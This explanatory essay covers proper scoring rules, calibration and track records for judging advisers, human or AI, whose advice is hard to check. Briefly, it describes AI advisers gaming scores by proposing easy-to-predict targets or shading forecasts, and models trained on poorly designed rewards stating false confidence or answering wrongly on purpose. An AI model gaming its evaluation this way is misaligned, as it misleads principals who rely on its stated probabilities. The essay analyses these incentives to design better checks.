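# Proper scoring rules and track records for advisers whose recommendations are hard to check

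## What is being graded when advice cannot be checked?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the observed outcome into a score. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets a better score if it rains than if it stays dry. A scoring rule is strictly proper when stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. A track record is the full list of a forecaster's scored forecasts, including those that turned out badly. Meteorologists developed much of this method to grade weather forecasts, but it can also help anyone who must act on advice they cannot judge.

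The principal, meaning the person or body that asks for advice and decides what to do, often knows far less about the matter than the adviser, who may be a human expert or an AI system. A principal who does not understand the matter will find it hard to notice a mistake in the answer, even if the answer sounds clear. People increasingly make decisions on the advice of AI systems, and Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory research note, suggests that if AI speeds up technological change, people may come to need such advice just to understand what is going on.

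### The layperson's problem

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot find out whether it is true, and exoteric otherwise. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the novice is also poorly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But the novice can watch a debate and notice that one expert answers every objection while the rival leaves some standing. Goldman counts this as some evidence of superior knowledge, though he thinks it needs careful handling, because a practised debater or a coached witness can look better informed than they are.

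Goldman goes through the other evidence a novice might use to judge experts. Agreement from a second expert helps only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Followers who repeat the first expert's view either way add nothing, however many there are. Credentials ultimately rest on agreement too, with whoever awarded them. Experts' interests are easier to find out about and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But a novice who knows that an expert has a motive to distort the truth still does not know what the truth is.

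Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best source of evidence, because some claims that a novice cannot check when they are made become easy to check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such claims right has shown knowledge that the novice can verify without acquiring it. The same goes for claims of the form "if you apply this treatment, the system will work again", which is roughly the form that practical advice takes. Goldman acknowledges that novices only occasionally have access to a record, and a juror cannot leave the courtroom to compile one for each expert witness.

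One experiment suggests that an AI adviser's past errors reduce its persuasiveness much more when people see the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The model was told which answer to argue for, true or false. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Among students who never learned the correct answers, it won the fifth argument 90% of the time after arguing for four correct answers and 89% of the time after arguing for four wrong ones. In a separate run, where students saw the correct answer after every conversation,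 it won 95% of the time after four correct answers and 61% of the time after four wrong ones.

The fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, which makes persuasion easy. So the team ran another experiment, in which they assigned feedback at random and ended on a question the student had answered confidently and correctly. With feedback, the assistant that had been right so far persuaded the student 67% of the time, and the one that had been wrong did so 21% of the time. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Students who knew something about a question could still partly judge the arguments themselves. In the first conversation, which concerned a question the student felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood (pooling the first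 two experiments). The participants were undergraduates in conversations that lasted little more than a minute, and people with real money to spend would presumably judge the arguments more carefully.

### A foundation with 200 decisions

Suppose a foundation asks an AI adviser on 200 occasions which of two projects to fund. Each time, the adviser recommends one, gives its reasons, and states the probability that the project, if funded, will meet a stated target within two years. For example, given a vaccination drive and a tutoring scheme, it might recommend the drive and give it a 70% chance of reaching 5,000 children within two years. The foundation's staff can read the reasons but cannot tell whether they are good, so they fund the drive and wait to see whether it meets the target.

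The staff could try to grade four different things here, and each calls for different information.

To grade the argument, they would have to check the premises (is the cold chain in that district reliable? do parents there accept the vaccine?) and how well these support the conclusion, which they lack the expertise to do. They can report whether the argument convinced them, but as Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) observes, it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true.

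Grading the forecast takes no expertise in vaccination. The staff need only the number 70% and, two years later, a count of vaccinated children. The score depends only on the forecast, whose accuracy may not match the quality of the argument.

The recommendation, unlike the forecast, is a claim about two projects. It was good if the vaccination drive was the better use of the money, but the number of children reached shows only how the drive turned out. If the drive reaches its 5,000 children but the tutoring scheme would have done far more good for the same sum, the forecast looks fine and the recommendation was poor. If the adviser states 95%, the drive narrowly misses its target, and the tutoring scheme would have collapsed within a month, the forecast scores terribly even though the foundation picked the better project. Meeting the target is also not the same as achieving what the foundation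 cares about, since a project may be very likely to meet a modest target and still not be worth funding.

Meteorologists make a related distinction. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists three ways a forecast can be good, taken from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. It can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), or help somebody decide better (value). A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value. A model forecast that puts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots has poor quality on most measures, yet it can still be very useful to the person who writes the public forecast. A score for the foundation's 70% measures quality, but the foundation would like to know about value.

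Finally, the staff could grade the adviser to decide how far to rely on the next piece of advice. Nobody has scored that advice yet, so they would have to infer how good it is likely to be from the results of many earlier recommendations.

### The basic measures

A forecast question is a question that a later observation can settle. In the example it is "Will the vaccination drive reach 5,000 children within two years of the first payment?" The question resolves at the moment it gets its answer, yes or no. The wording has to be tight enough that two honest people would resolve it the same way, so the foundation should decide beforehand whether a child who received one dose out of two counts. (Meteorologists also use "resolution" for a property of forecasts, a relative of what is described below as discrimination.)

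The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The 70% forecast scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the project meets its target and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

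The formula comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those in common use today. He worried that existing grading systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to predict the weather. With squared gaps, even a forecaster who cares only about the expected score does best by stating an honest probability.

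Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. The foundation's adviser is well calibrated if, among all the projects to which it gives 70%, about 70% meet their targets, and likewise for its other probabilities. Brier reported a series of 85 rain forecasts that fell short of this. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. (Goldman also writes of "calibration", following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, but means something else by it: judging another expert by one's own opinions on the subject.)

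Discrimination is the degree to which an adviser gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Those 85 forecasts had a good deal of it, since it rained on only 7% of the occasions when the forecasters put the chance below 20%. An adviser can also be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If 120 of the foundation's 200 funded projects meet their targets, an adviser that gave every project 60% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its probabilities would be useless for telling a promising project from a doubtful one. A second adviser might give 90% to 100 of the projects, of which 90 succeed, and 30% to the other 100, of which 30 succeed. (It may well recommend a project at 30% if the alternative looks worse.) This adviser would be just as well calibrated, but it would have given an average of 75% to the projects that succeeded and 37.5% to those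 that failed.

The Brier score reflects both properties. The adviser that always stated 60% would average 0.24, and the one that separated strong projects from weak ones would average 0.15.

Whether a score of 0.15 is impressive depends on how hard the questions were, so it has to be compared with the score of a reference forecast, which the adviser must beat to show skill. The reference might be a base rate, a market price or a crowd's estimate. If about 60% of the foundation's earlier grants met their targets, anyone with access to the files could have forecast 60% all two hundred times, and the score to beat is 0.24. In a small example Brier worked through, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored about 0.10 on today's scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21. But nobody could have known beforehand that the rate would be exactly 30%, so Brier pointed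 out that in practice the comparison comes from climate records. An estimate of 20% from those records would have scored 0.22. For the same reason, the foundation should take its 60% from grants made before the adviser arrived.

The adviser's track record consists of all 200 forecasts with their outcomes and scores. Leaving out even a few can make the record misleading. If we removed the ten failed projects to which the adviser with the 0.15 average had given a 90% chance of success, its average over the remaining 190 would fall to about 0.12, and it would appear never to have been confident and wrong.

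### Where the example gets difficult

The rain forecaster learns the answer within hours, but the foundation waits two years. If it asks for advice once a week, it will have acted on more than a hundred recommendations before the first question resolves, and the last question resolves almost six years after the first request. By then the company behind the AI adviser may have withdrawn the model, leaving the foundation with a complete record of a system it can no longer consult. Jones and colleagues mention financial, dietary and career advice as other cases where feedback comes late, and add that results often depend on much besides the advice. If a vaccination drive fails because a flood closed the roads, the 70% forecast still scores 0.49.

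The foundation also never sees what the rejected projects would have done with the money. The 200 pairs contain 400 projects, and it observes only the 200 it funds, but it would need the results of the other 200 to grade the recommendations. Both projects in every pair might be strong, with a 95% chance of success for one and 80% for the other. If the adviser picked the weaker one each time, about 160 of the funded projects would still meet their targets, and the foundation would probably be very pleased.

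An adviser's score also depends on the target chosen for each project, and a foundation that knows little about vaccination or tutoring may well ask the adviser to propose one. The adviser could suggest "reaches 5,000 children" or "spends its first-year budget on schedule". If 95% of projects spend their budget on schedule, an adviser that states 95% every time will average just under 0.05, far better than the 0.15 above, without knowing anything about which projects work. This can happen even if the adviser intends no trick, because the foundation's staff may ask for a clear, measurable target, and targets that are easy to measure may also tend to be easy to predict.

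## Why does a proper scoring rule reward honest probabilities?

Suppose the foundation made up its own scoring rule instead of using Brier's. It might take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 if the project meets its target, 0 if not) and award 1 − |p − y| points. An adviser that says 70% would then get 0.7 points if the project succeeds and 0.3 if it fails.

Now suppose the adviser believes the chance of success is 70% and wants to maximize its expected score, which is the average of the two possible scores weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Saying 70% gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, saying 90% gives 0.66, and saying 100% gives 0.70. If the adviser believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected score is (1 − q) + p(2q − 1), which is a straight line in p. The adviser should therefore always say 100% if it thinks success is more likely than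 not, and 0% if it thinks success is less likely. The foundation would hear "100%" whether a project had a 95% chance or a 55% chance.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard reference on the theory, discuss this "linear score" as an example of a rule that is improper despite its intuitive appeal. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, point out that absolute error leads a forecaster to report the median. If a hundred projects each have a 70% chance of success, about 70 will succeed, so the median outcome is a success. The rule elicits the forecaster's honest median, but the foundation wanted the probability.

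### The proof for the Brier score

Squaring the gap fixes this. The Brier score is a loss, so lower is better again. An adviser with belief q that reports p expects to lose

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right depends only on the adviser's belief, so the report can't change it. The second term is zero if the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper.

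An honest adviser that believes the project has a 70% chance of success expects to lose 0.21. If it says 90% instead, it expects to lose 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is 0.04 more. Saying 90% will still give it a better score the 70% of the time that the project succeeds, but the extra loss when the project fails is large enough to outweigh those gains on average.

Much of the literature uses rewards instead of losses, which is a nuisance for anyone comparing papers. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work treats lower as better, while Gneiting and Raftery's influential paper does the opposite. The reward form of the Brier score is

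2p(ω) − Σp²,

where ω is the outcome that occurs, p(ω) is the probability the adviser gave it, and Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible outcomes. For a yes/no question this equals 1 − 2(p − y)². A 70% forecast therefore earns 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number never changes which report is best, so the two forms give the same incentives.

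The reward form also shows how the squared rule corrects the linear rule's incentive to exaggerate. The first term, 2p(ω), is the linear score doubled, and alone it would lead the adviser to report 100%. The second term is a penalty for concentrating the forecast, which is 1 for a forecast of 100% but only 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. At the honest report, a slight change in the forecast would change the expected first term and the penalty by equal amounts, so the expected score is highest there.

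Proper scoring rules also work with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* describes decision analysis courses that set multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to every answer. Under the quadratic reward, a student who assigns 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four answers gets 0.5 if the first is correct and −0.1 if the last is.

### The logarithmic score

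The other widely used rule is the logarithmic score, −ln p(ω), which is also a loss. It depends only on the probability the adviser gave to what happened. A 70% forecast loses 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the rule in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel mention that the forecasting platform Metaculus uses it, while its rival Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

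It is strictly proper as well. The extra loss from reporting p with belief q is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else. Saying 90% when believing 70% costs about 0.15 on this scale.

The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. If an adviser gives an event a 99% probability and it doesn't happen, the adviser loses 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the Brier loss rises only to 0.998, but the logarithmic loss rises to 6.9. At 100%, the logarithmic loss is infinite, and the adviser's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

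### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

These two rules belong to an infinite family, and one picture covers all of it. Use the reward form, and draw a convex curve G (one that bends upwards, like a bowl) over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When the adviser reports p, draw the tangent to the curve at p. Pay the adviser the height of that tangent at the right-hand end if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand end if it doesn't. In symbols:

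- reward if the event happens: G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)
- reward if it doesn't: G(p) − pG′(p)

An adviser with belief q expects a score equal to the height at q of the tangent it chooses, because a straight line's height at q is the average of its heights at 0 and 1, weighted by 1 − q and q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the adviser can expect at most G(q), the height of the curve at q. It achieves this expected score by reporting q, which selects the tangent that touches the curve there.

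Conversely, every proper rule has a corresponding convex curve. Under any rule, the expected reward for each possible report is a straight line when plotted against the adviser's belief. The best expected reward at each belief is given by the highest of these lines at that point, and the curve formed this way is always convex. If the rule is proper, the line for report q must touch the curve at belief q. If the rule is strictly proper, the curve also has no straight stretches.

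John McCarthy published this characterisation in 1956 for questions with finitely many answers. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended McCarthy's result using convex analysis. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a version for outcomes of almost any kind, subject to a mild condition about infinite scores.

The expected cost of a lie is the gap at q between the curve and the wrong tangent:

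G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p).

Mathematicians call this gap the Bregman divergence of G. For the quadratic reward, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)². At a belief of 70%, the curve is at 0.58 and the tangent drawn at 90% is at 0.50. The gap of 0.08 is twice the earlier 0.04 because this form of the reward doubles the squared difference between the two probabilities. For the logarithmic score, the same formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

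### Which mistakes cost most

Every strictly proper rule gives honest probabilities the best expected score, but rules differ in how heavily they penalize dishonesty and error. The penalty depends on how sharply the rule's expected-score curve bends. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so a ten-point error receives the same expected penalty near 50% as near 0%. The logarithmic curve bends much more sharply near 0% and 100%, so the same error is penalized more heavily there.

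| Belief | Report | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| 11% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.169 |

This matters even if nobody lies, because honest advisers make mistakes. As Waghmare and Ziegel stress, two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose a kind of disaster truly has a 1% chance each year, and one adviser always says 0.01% while another always says 4%. The first does better under the Brier score (an excess loss of 0.0001 against 0.0009), but the second does better under the logarithmic score (0.017 against 0.036). Whether it is worse to be a hundred times too low or four times too high depends on what the principal will do with the number, so proving that a rule rewards honesty doesn't settle which error is worse.

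The principal can build the stakes of a decision into the scoring rule. Suppose the foundation has funded a vaccination drive and must decide whether to order supplies for a follow-up round early. Ordering early saves $4,000 if the drive meets its target and wastes $6,000 if it doesn't, so it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%. A rule can match these stakes by deducting 0.6 points if the adviser says 60% or more and the drive fails, and 0.4 points if the adviser says less than 60% and the drive succeeds. The adviser then expects to lose the fewest points by reporting a probability on the same side of 60% as the one it believes.

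That rule is proper but not strictly proper. It is enough for this one decision, but the adviser faces the same charge whether it says 61% or 99%. To get a strictly proper rule, the foundation has to add up such charges over many thresholds. For a threshold t, the charge is t for a false "above" and 1 − t for a false "below". The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from some technicalities, every proper rule for yes/no questions is a weighted sum of these simple rules. The sum is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight.

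Equal weight on all thresholds gives the Brier score. If an adviser says 70% and the project fails, the adviser receives a penalty of t at every threshold t up to 0.70, and with a weight of 2 these penalties add up to 0.49. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. It suits decisions where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand matters, such as insurance against rare disasters. A foundation that mostly faces the 60% decision could use the Brier score plus some extra weight near 60%, which would still be strictly proper.

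The same sum explains why a proper score measures a forecast's usefulness as well as its honesty. *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025), a dissertation on scoring rules, treats such scores as measuring the payoff of a rational decision-maker who relies on the forecast. A Brier score then roughly measures how well the forecast would serve someone who doesn't yet know which threshold they will face.

### What the proof takes for granted

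The proof assumes that the question will resolve, and will resolve the same way whatever the adviser says. This can easily fail when the forecast is part of advice, since a low probability may lead the foundation to drop the project, and then nobody learns how it would have done. The proof also assumes that the adviser cares only about its expected score. An adviser that wants the foundation to fund a particular project may care much more about that than about a few hundredths of a Brier point.

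Even an adviser with no stake in the projects may have reason to misreport if the principal uses the scores carelessly. Suppose two advisers both think an event is 70% likely, and the foundation will give a contract to whichever scores better on this question. If one says 70% and the other says 71%, the second has a 70% chance of winning, because the higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens. Frongillo and Waggoner note that contests with a single winner distort incentives in this way, and that researchers have designed selection procedures that avoid or reduce the problem.

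Comparing the adviser with a reference forecast can also make a proper rule improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the adviser's average loss divided by the reference forecast's average loss. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper. Suppose there is a single question and the reference forecast is 60%. The reference loses 0.16 if the project succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. Dividing by its loss multiplies the adviser's loss by about 6 after a success but by less than 3 after a failure, so errors count for less when the project fails. An adviser that believes 70% would then get the best expected score by reporting 84%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from this sort of hedging becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. It would hardly matter over the foundation's 200 questions,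 but it might over five. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, provided the adviser has no influence on the reference.

### Small lies are cheap, and so is laziness

The penalty for a small lie is tiny. Under the Brier rule, misreporting a probability by ten percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.01, and misreporting it by one point worsens it by 0.0001. A tangent stays very close to a smooth curve near the point where they touch, so under any smooth rule the penalty for a small error shrinks with its square. The principal can raise the stakes by paying more per point of score, but small lies will still lose the adviser far less than large ones. An adviser with even a slight reason to shade its forecast, such as wanting to look decisive or not wanting to upset anyone, will often accept the penalty.

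A scoring rule can make honesty optimal and still give the adviser no reason to do research. Suppose the foundation pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) per question. The adviser that says 60% about every project averages a score of 0.24 and earns $76 per question, while the one that says 90% or 30% averages 0.15 and earns $85. If telling strong projects from weak ones takes $20 worth of work per question, the extra $9 doesn't cover it, so the adviser will skip the work and honestly report 60%.

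*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies a model in which the principal announces the rule, and the adviser decides whether to pay for private evidence, then reports a probability. Payments must stay between zero and a fixed maximum. The principal doesn't know what the research costs, so she looks for the rule that would get the adviser to do it at the highest possible cost. The paper builds on work by Li and colleagues, who found that for an adviser indifferent to risk, the best curve is a V with its point at the prior, the probability the adviser would give without any research.

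In the foundation's case, a rule of this kind is a choice between two bets. A report above 60% pays $66.67 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. A report below 60% pays $100 if the project fails and nothing if it succeeds. An adviser that has done no research expects $40 from either bet. If research moves its probability to 90%, it expects $60, and if research moves it to 30%, it expects $70. Research therefore raises the expected payment by $25 on average, compared with $9 under the Brier score, and now more than covers the $20 cost of the work.

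But the V has straight sides, so the rule is no longer strictly proper, and an adviser that found a 90% chance would expect the same score if it reported 65%. The foundation still gets its research done, but it can't rely on the exact probability. That seems acceptable if it only wants to know whether a project is better or worse than usual, but not if it wants a track record that shows calibration. It could mix the two rules, though the mix would serve each aim less well.

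### Advisers who dislike risk

When the score is money, people may also care about more than its expected value. Liu and Saona give an example with the payment rule above. An analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst takes the certain 75 and tells the investor that the project has a 50% chance.

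People who are less averse to risk distort their reports less. Liu and Saona model risk aversion with exponential utility, −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and θ measures the dislike of risk. With payments in dollars, θ = 0.02 describes someone who would accept about $28 in place of a 50% chance of $100. Under the same rule, that person's best report is about 64% when they actually believe the probability is 75%.

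If the principal knows θ, she can fix the rule. Liu and Saona show that a rule is proper for such an adviser exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs), where s is the payment, behave like a proper loss. So she can start from the Brier score and work backwards to the payments. With θ = 0.02 and payments from $0 to $100, a report of 75% would pay about $83 after a success and $24 after a failure, and a report of 50% would pay $52 either way. The cautious analyst values the honest report of 75% at about $61 and now prefers it to the sure $52.

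She usually won't know θ, though, so she would need a single rule that works for every θ. Liu and Saona find that, except for reports of complete certainty, such a rule either ignores the report or pays one fixed amount if the outcome the adviser called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. She can therefore learn at most which side of 50% the adviser's belief is on.

The known way to avoid this problem is to have the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of paying dollars for it. Someone who wants the prize should maximise their chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule, and it became the preferred method for eliciting beliefs in their experiments.

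### An experiment in which explaining the incentives backfired

In theory, the lottery version is about as good as a proper scoring rule can be. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to it as the theory predicts. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 3 in 10, and then asked for the chance that the urn was red, so the right answer was the number on the screen. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

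All the students heard that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the exact chances for each possible report and got feedback after each of the ten rounds. Another group of 60 got no numbers about the incentives. The informed students gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the uninformed. Only 15% of the informed students were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the uninformed.

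When the true chance was something other than 50%, the informed students misreported it 52.8% of the time, and more than half of these false reports lay between the true chance and 50%. The chances of winning shown on the screen may explain why. When the true chance of red is 80%, reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue, and it lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Some students stayed at 50%, which gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

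Danz and colleagues ran further versions of the experiment to find out why students misreported. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%, so difficulty with the arithmetic caused some of them. In another version, students learned about the incentives only through feedback, and their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Risk aversion, measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

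The informed group also drifted towards 50% when the students gave estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn. That task took thought, so the drift was not limited to the odd task of repeating a number from a screen. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage truthful reports.

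None of this makes improper rules a better choice. The 2022 paper cites earlier studies in which proper incentives did better than improper ones, and improper ones better than none. For a foundation with human advisers, the sensible course is probably to use a proper rule, tell them truthfully that honest probabilities give the best expected score, and keep the payoff table for those who ask. (Only one of the 60 uninformed students did.)

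### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers can apply a proper scoring rule to a language model during training. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that proper scoring rules are the same mathematical objects as the loss functions of machine learning. A language model learns from text by giving a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce its logarithmic score. The score is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

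That makes a model's predictions of text honest, but not necessarily its advice. A model that writes "I am 70% sure" has produced a likely sentence, but the logarithmic score for text does not tie the 70% to how often the model is right. Later training by reinforcement, where the model produces whole answers and gets a reward for each, may not help either. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence does not affect it, so the model can say 99% every time without losing any reward.

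The remedy is to put the stated probability into the reward. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, let p be the confidence the model states, and let the reward be c − (p − c)², which is correctness minus the Brier score. If the answer has a chance q of being correct, the expected reward is

q² − (p − q)².

The first term grows with the chance of being correct, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence is honest. So this reward favours giving the best available answer and stating its probability honestly.

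Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the developers subtract the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still gets 0. A model trained this way would do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being correct is below roughly 65%. The Brier score avoids this problem because its losses have an upper limit.

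For forecasts the reward is simpler, since the model doesn't choose what counts as correct. The developers take questions that have already resolved but whose answers the model hasn't seen, and reward the model with the negative of its Brier score. Risk aversion doesn't affect the result, because training is designed to raise the average reward regardless of how much individual rewards vary. The argument holds whether or not the model wants a good score, as long as training keeps the changes that raise the average.

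Small errors are still penalized only weakly, which makes the training signal noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model says 75%. On average, its score is 0.0025 worse than if it had said 70%. But if the event happens, the 75% forecast scores 0.0275 better, and if it doesn't, 0.0725 worse. The difference on a single outcome is therefore at least ten times the average penalty, and 70% of the time it favors the less accurate forecast.

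## How many recommendations make a meaningful track record?

If the adviser gives a project a 70% chance of success and it fails, the foundation learns very little about the adviser. Even an ideal forecaster would see about three in ten such projects fail. A rival that said 60% would also get a better score on that project, even if 70% was exactly right.

Averaging scores over many questions helps because the effects of luck tend to cancel out, leaving those of skill. If the right probability is 70%, the score for saying 70% averages 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.18 (roughly, how far a single score tends to fall from the average). Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.18/√n, which is about 0.013 for 200 questions and half that for 800.

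### What an average score is made of

In another paper of 1973, Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability and find how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its success rate. Discrimination is the average squared gap between a group's success rate and the overall success rate. Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus itself, which is the score for stating the overall rate every time. Here are 20 forecasts from an imaginary adviser, 12 of them for projects that succeeded:

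| Stated probability | Projects | Successes | Success rate | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from overall 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Weighting each row by its number of projects gives a calibration error of 0.03 and a discrimination of 0.015. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.03 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.255.

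That is worse than the 0.24 the adviser would have scored by saying 60% every time, even though its favourites succeeded more often than the rest. If the foundation had read the adviser's 90% as 70% and its 20% as 40%, the score would have been 0.225. Overconfidence is often easy to correct by rescaling in this way, but rescaling can't add knowledge that the adviser lacks.

The opposite case is more dangerous. An adviser that always says 0% or 100% and is wrong one time in ten averages 0.10, an excellent score, despite claiming certainty every time. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI forecasters, reports calibration separately because a decision that weighs a probability against possible losses needs an accurate probability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test set in a simulated world, includes charts that show whether a model's errors come mainly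 from poor calibration or poor discrimination.

With only 20 forecasts, though, the split is mostly noise. Even if the adviser's probabilities were all exactly right, success rates in such small groups would differ from them by chance, and the calibration error would average 0.0245, barely below the observed 0.03. With 200 forecasts in the same proportions, chance alone would produce an average error of only about 0.0025, so an observed error of 0.03 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

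### Telling two advisers apart

Now suppose every project has a 70% chance of success, and one adviser always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first adviser scores 0.07 better than the second when a project succeeds and 0.13 worse when it fails. Its advantage averages 0.01 per project, as it would for any ten-point error, with a standard deviation of about 0.092.

To decide that the first adviser really is better, the foundation might use a one-sided 5% test, which would wrongly favour it at most 5% of the time if it were no better. The foundation would also like an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. Under the normal approximation, these two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, so the number of independent questions needed is

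n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 520.

With 200 questions, the better adviser would have the better average about 93% of the time, but its lead would pass the test only 46% of the time. So the foundation can use the record to make a decent guess about which adviser to prefer, but the record is rather poor proof that the guess is right.

Large errors show up much sooner. The expected difference grows with the square of the error and its standard deviation grows only in proportion, so an error twice as large takes a quarter as many questions to detect:

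| Second adviser's error | Expected difference per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,080 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 520 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 130 |
| 50 points | 0.25 | 21 |

The foundation can catch a grossly overconfident adviser even without a rival to compare it with. Suppose an adviser gives each of ten projects a 99% chance of success, and two or more fail. That would happen only 0.4% of the time if 99% were right, but 85% of the time if the true chance were 70%.

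These numbers also depend on both advisers answering the same questions, so that a run of bad luck hurts both. If they advised on separate projects, the foundation would need about 2,600 questions from each to detect the ten-point error. It should therefore ask every candidate adviser for a probability on every project, including those another adviser recommended.

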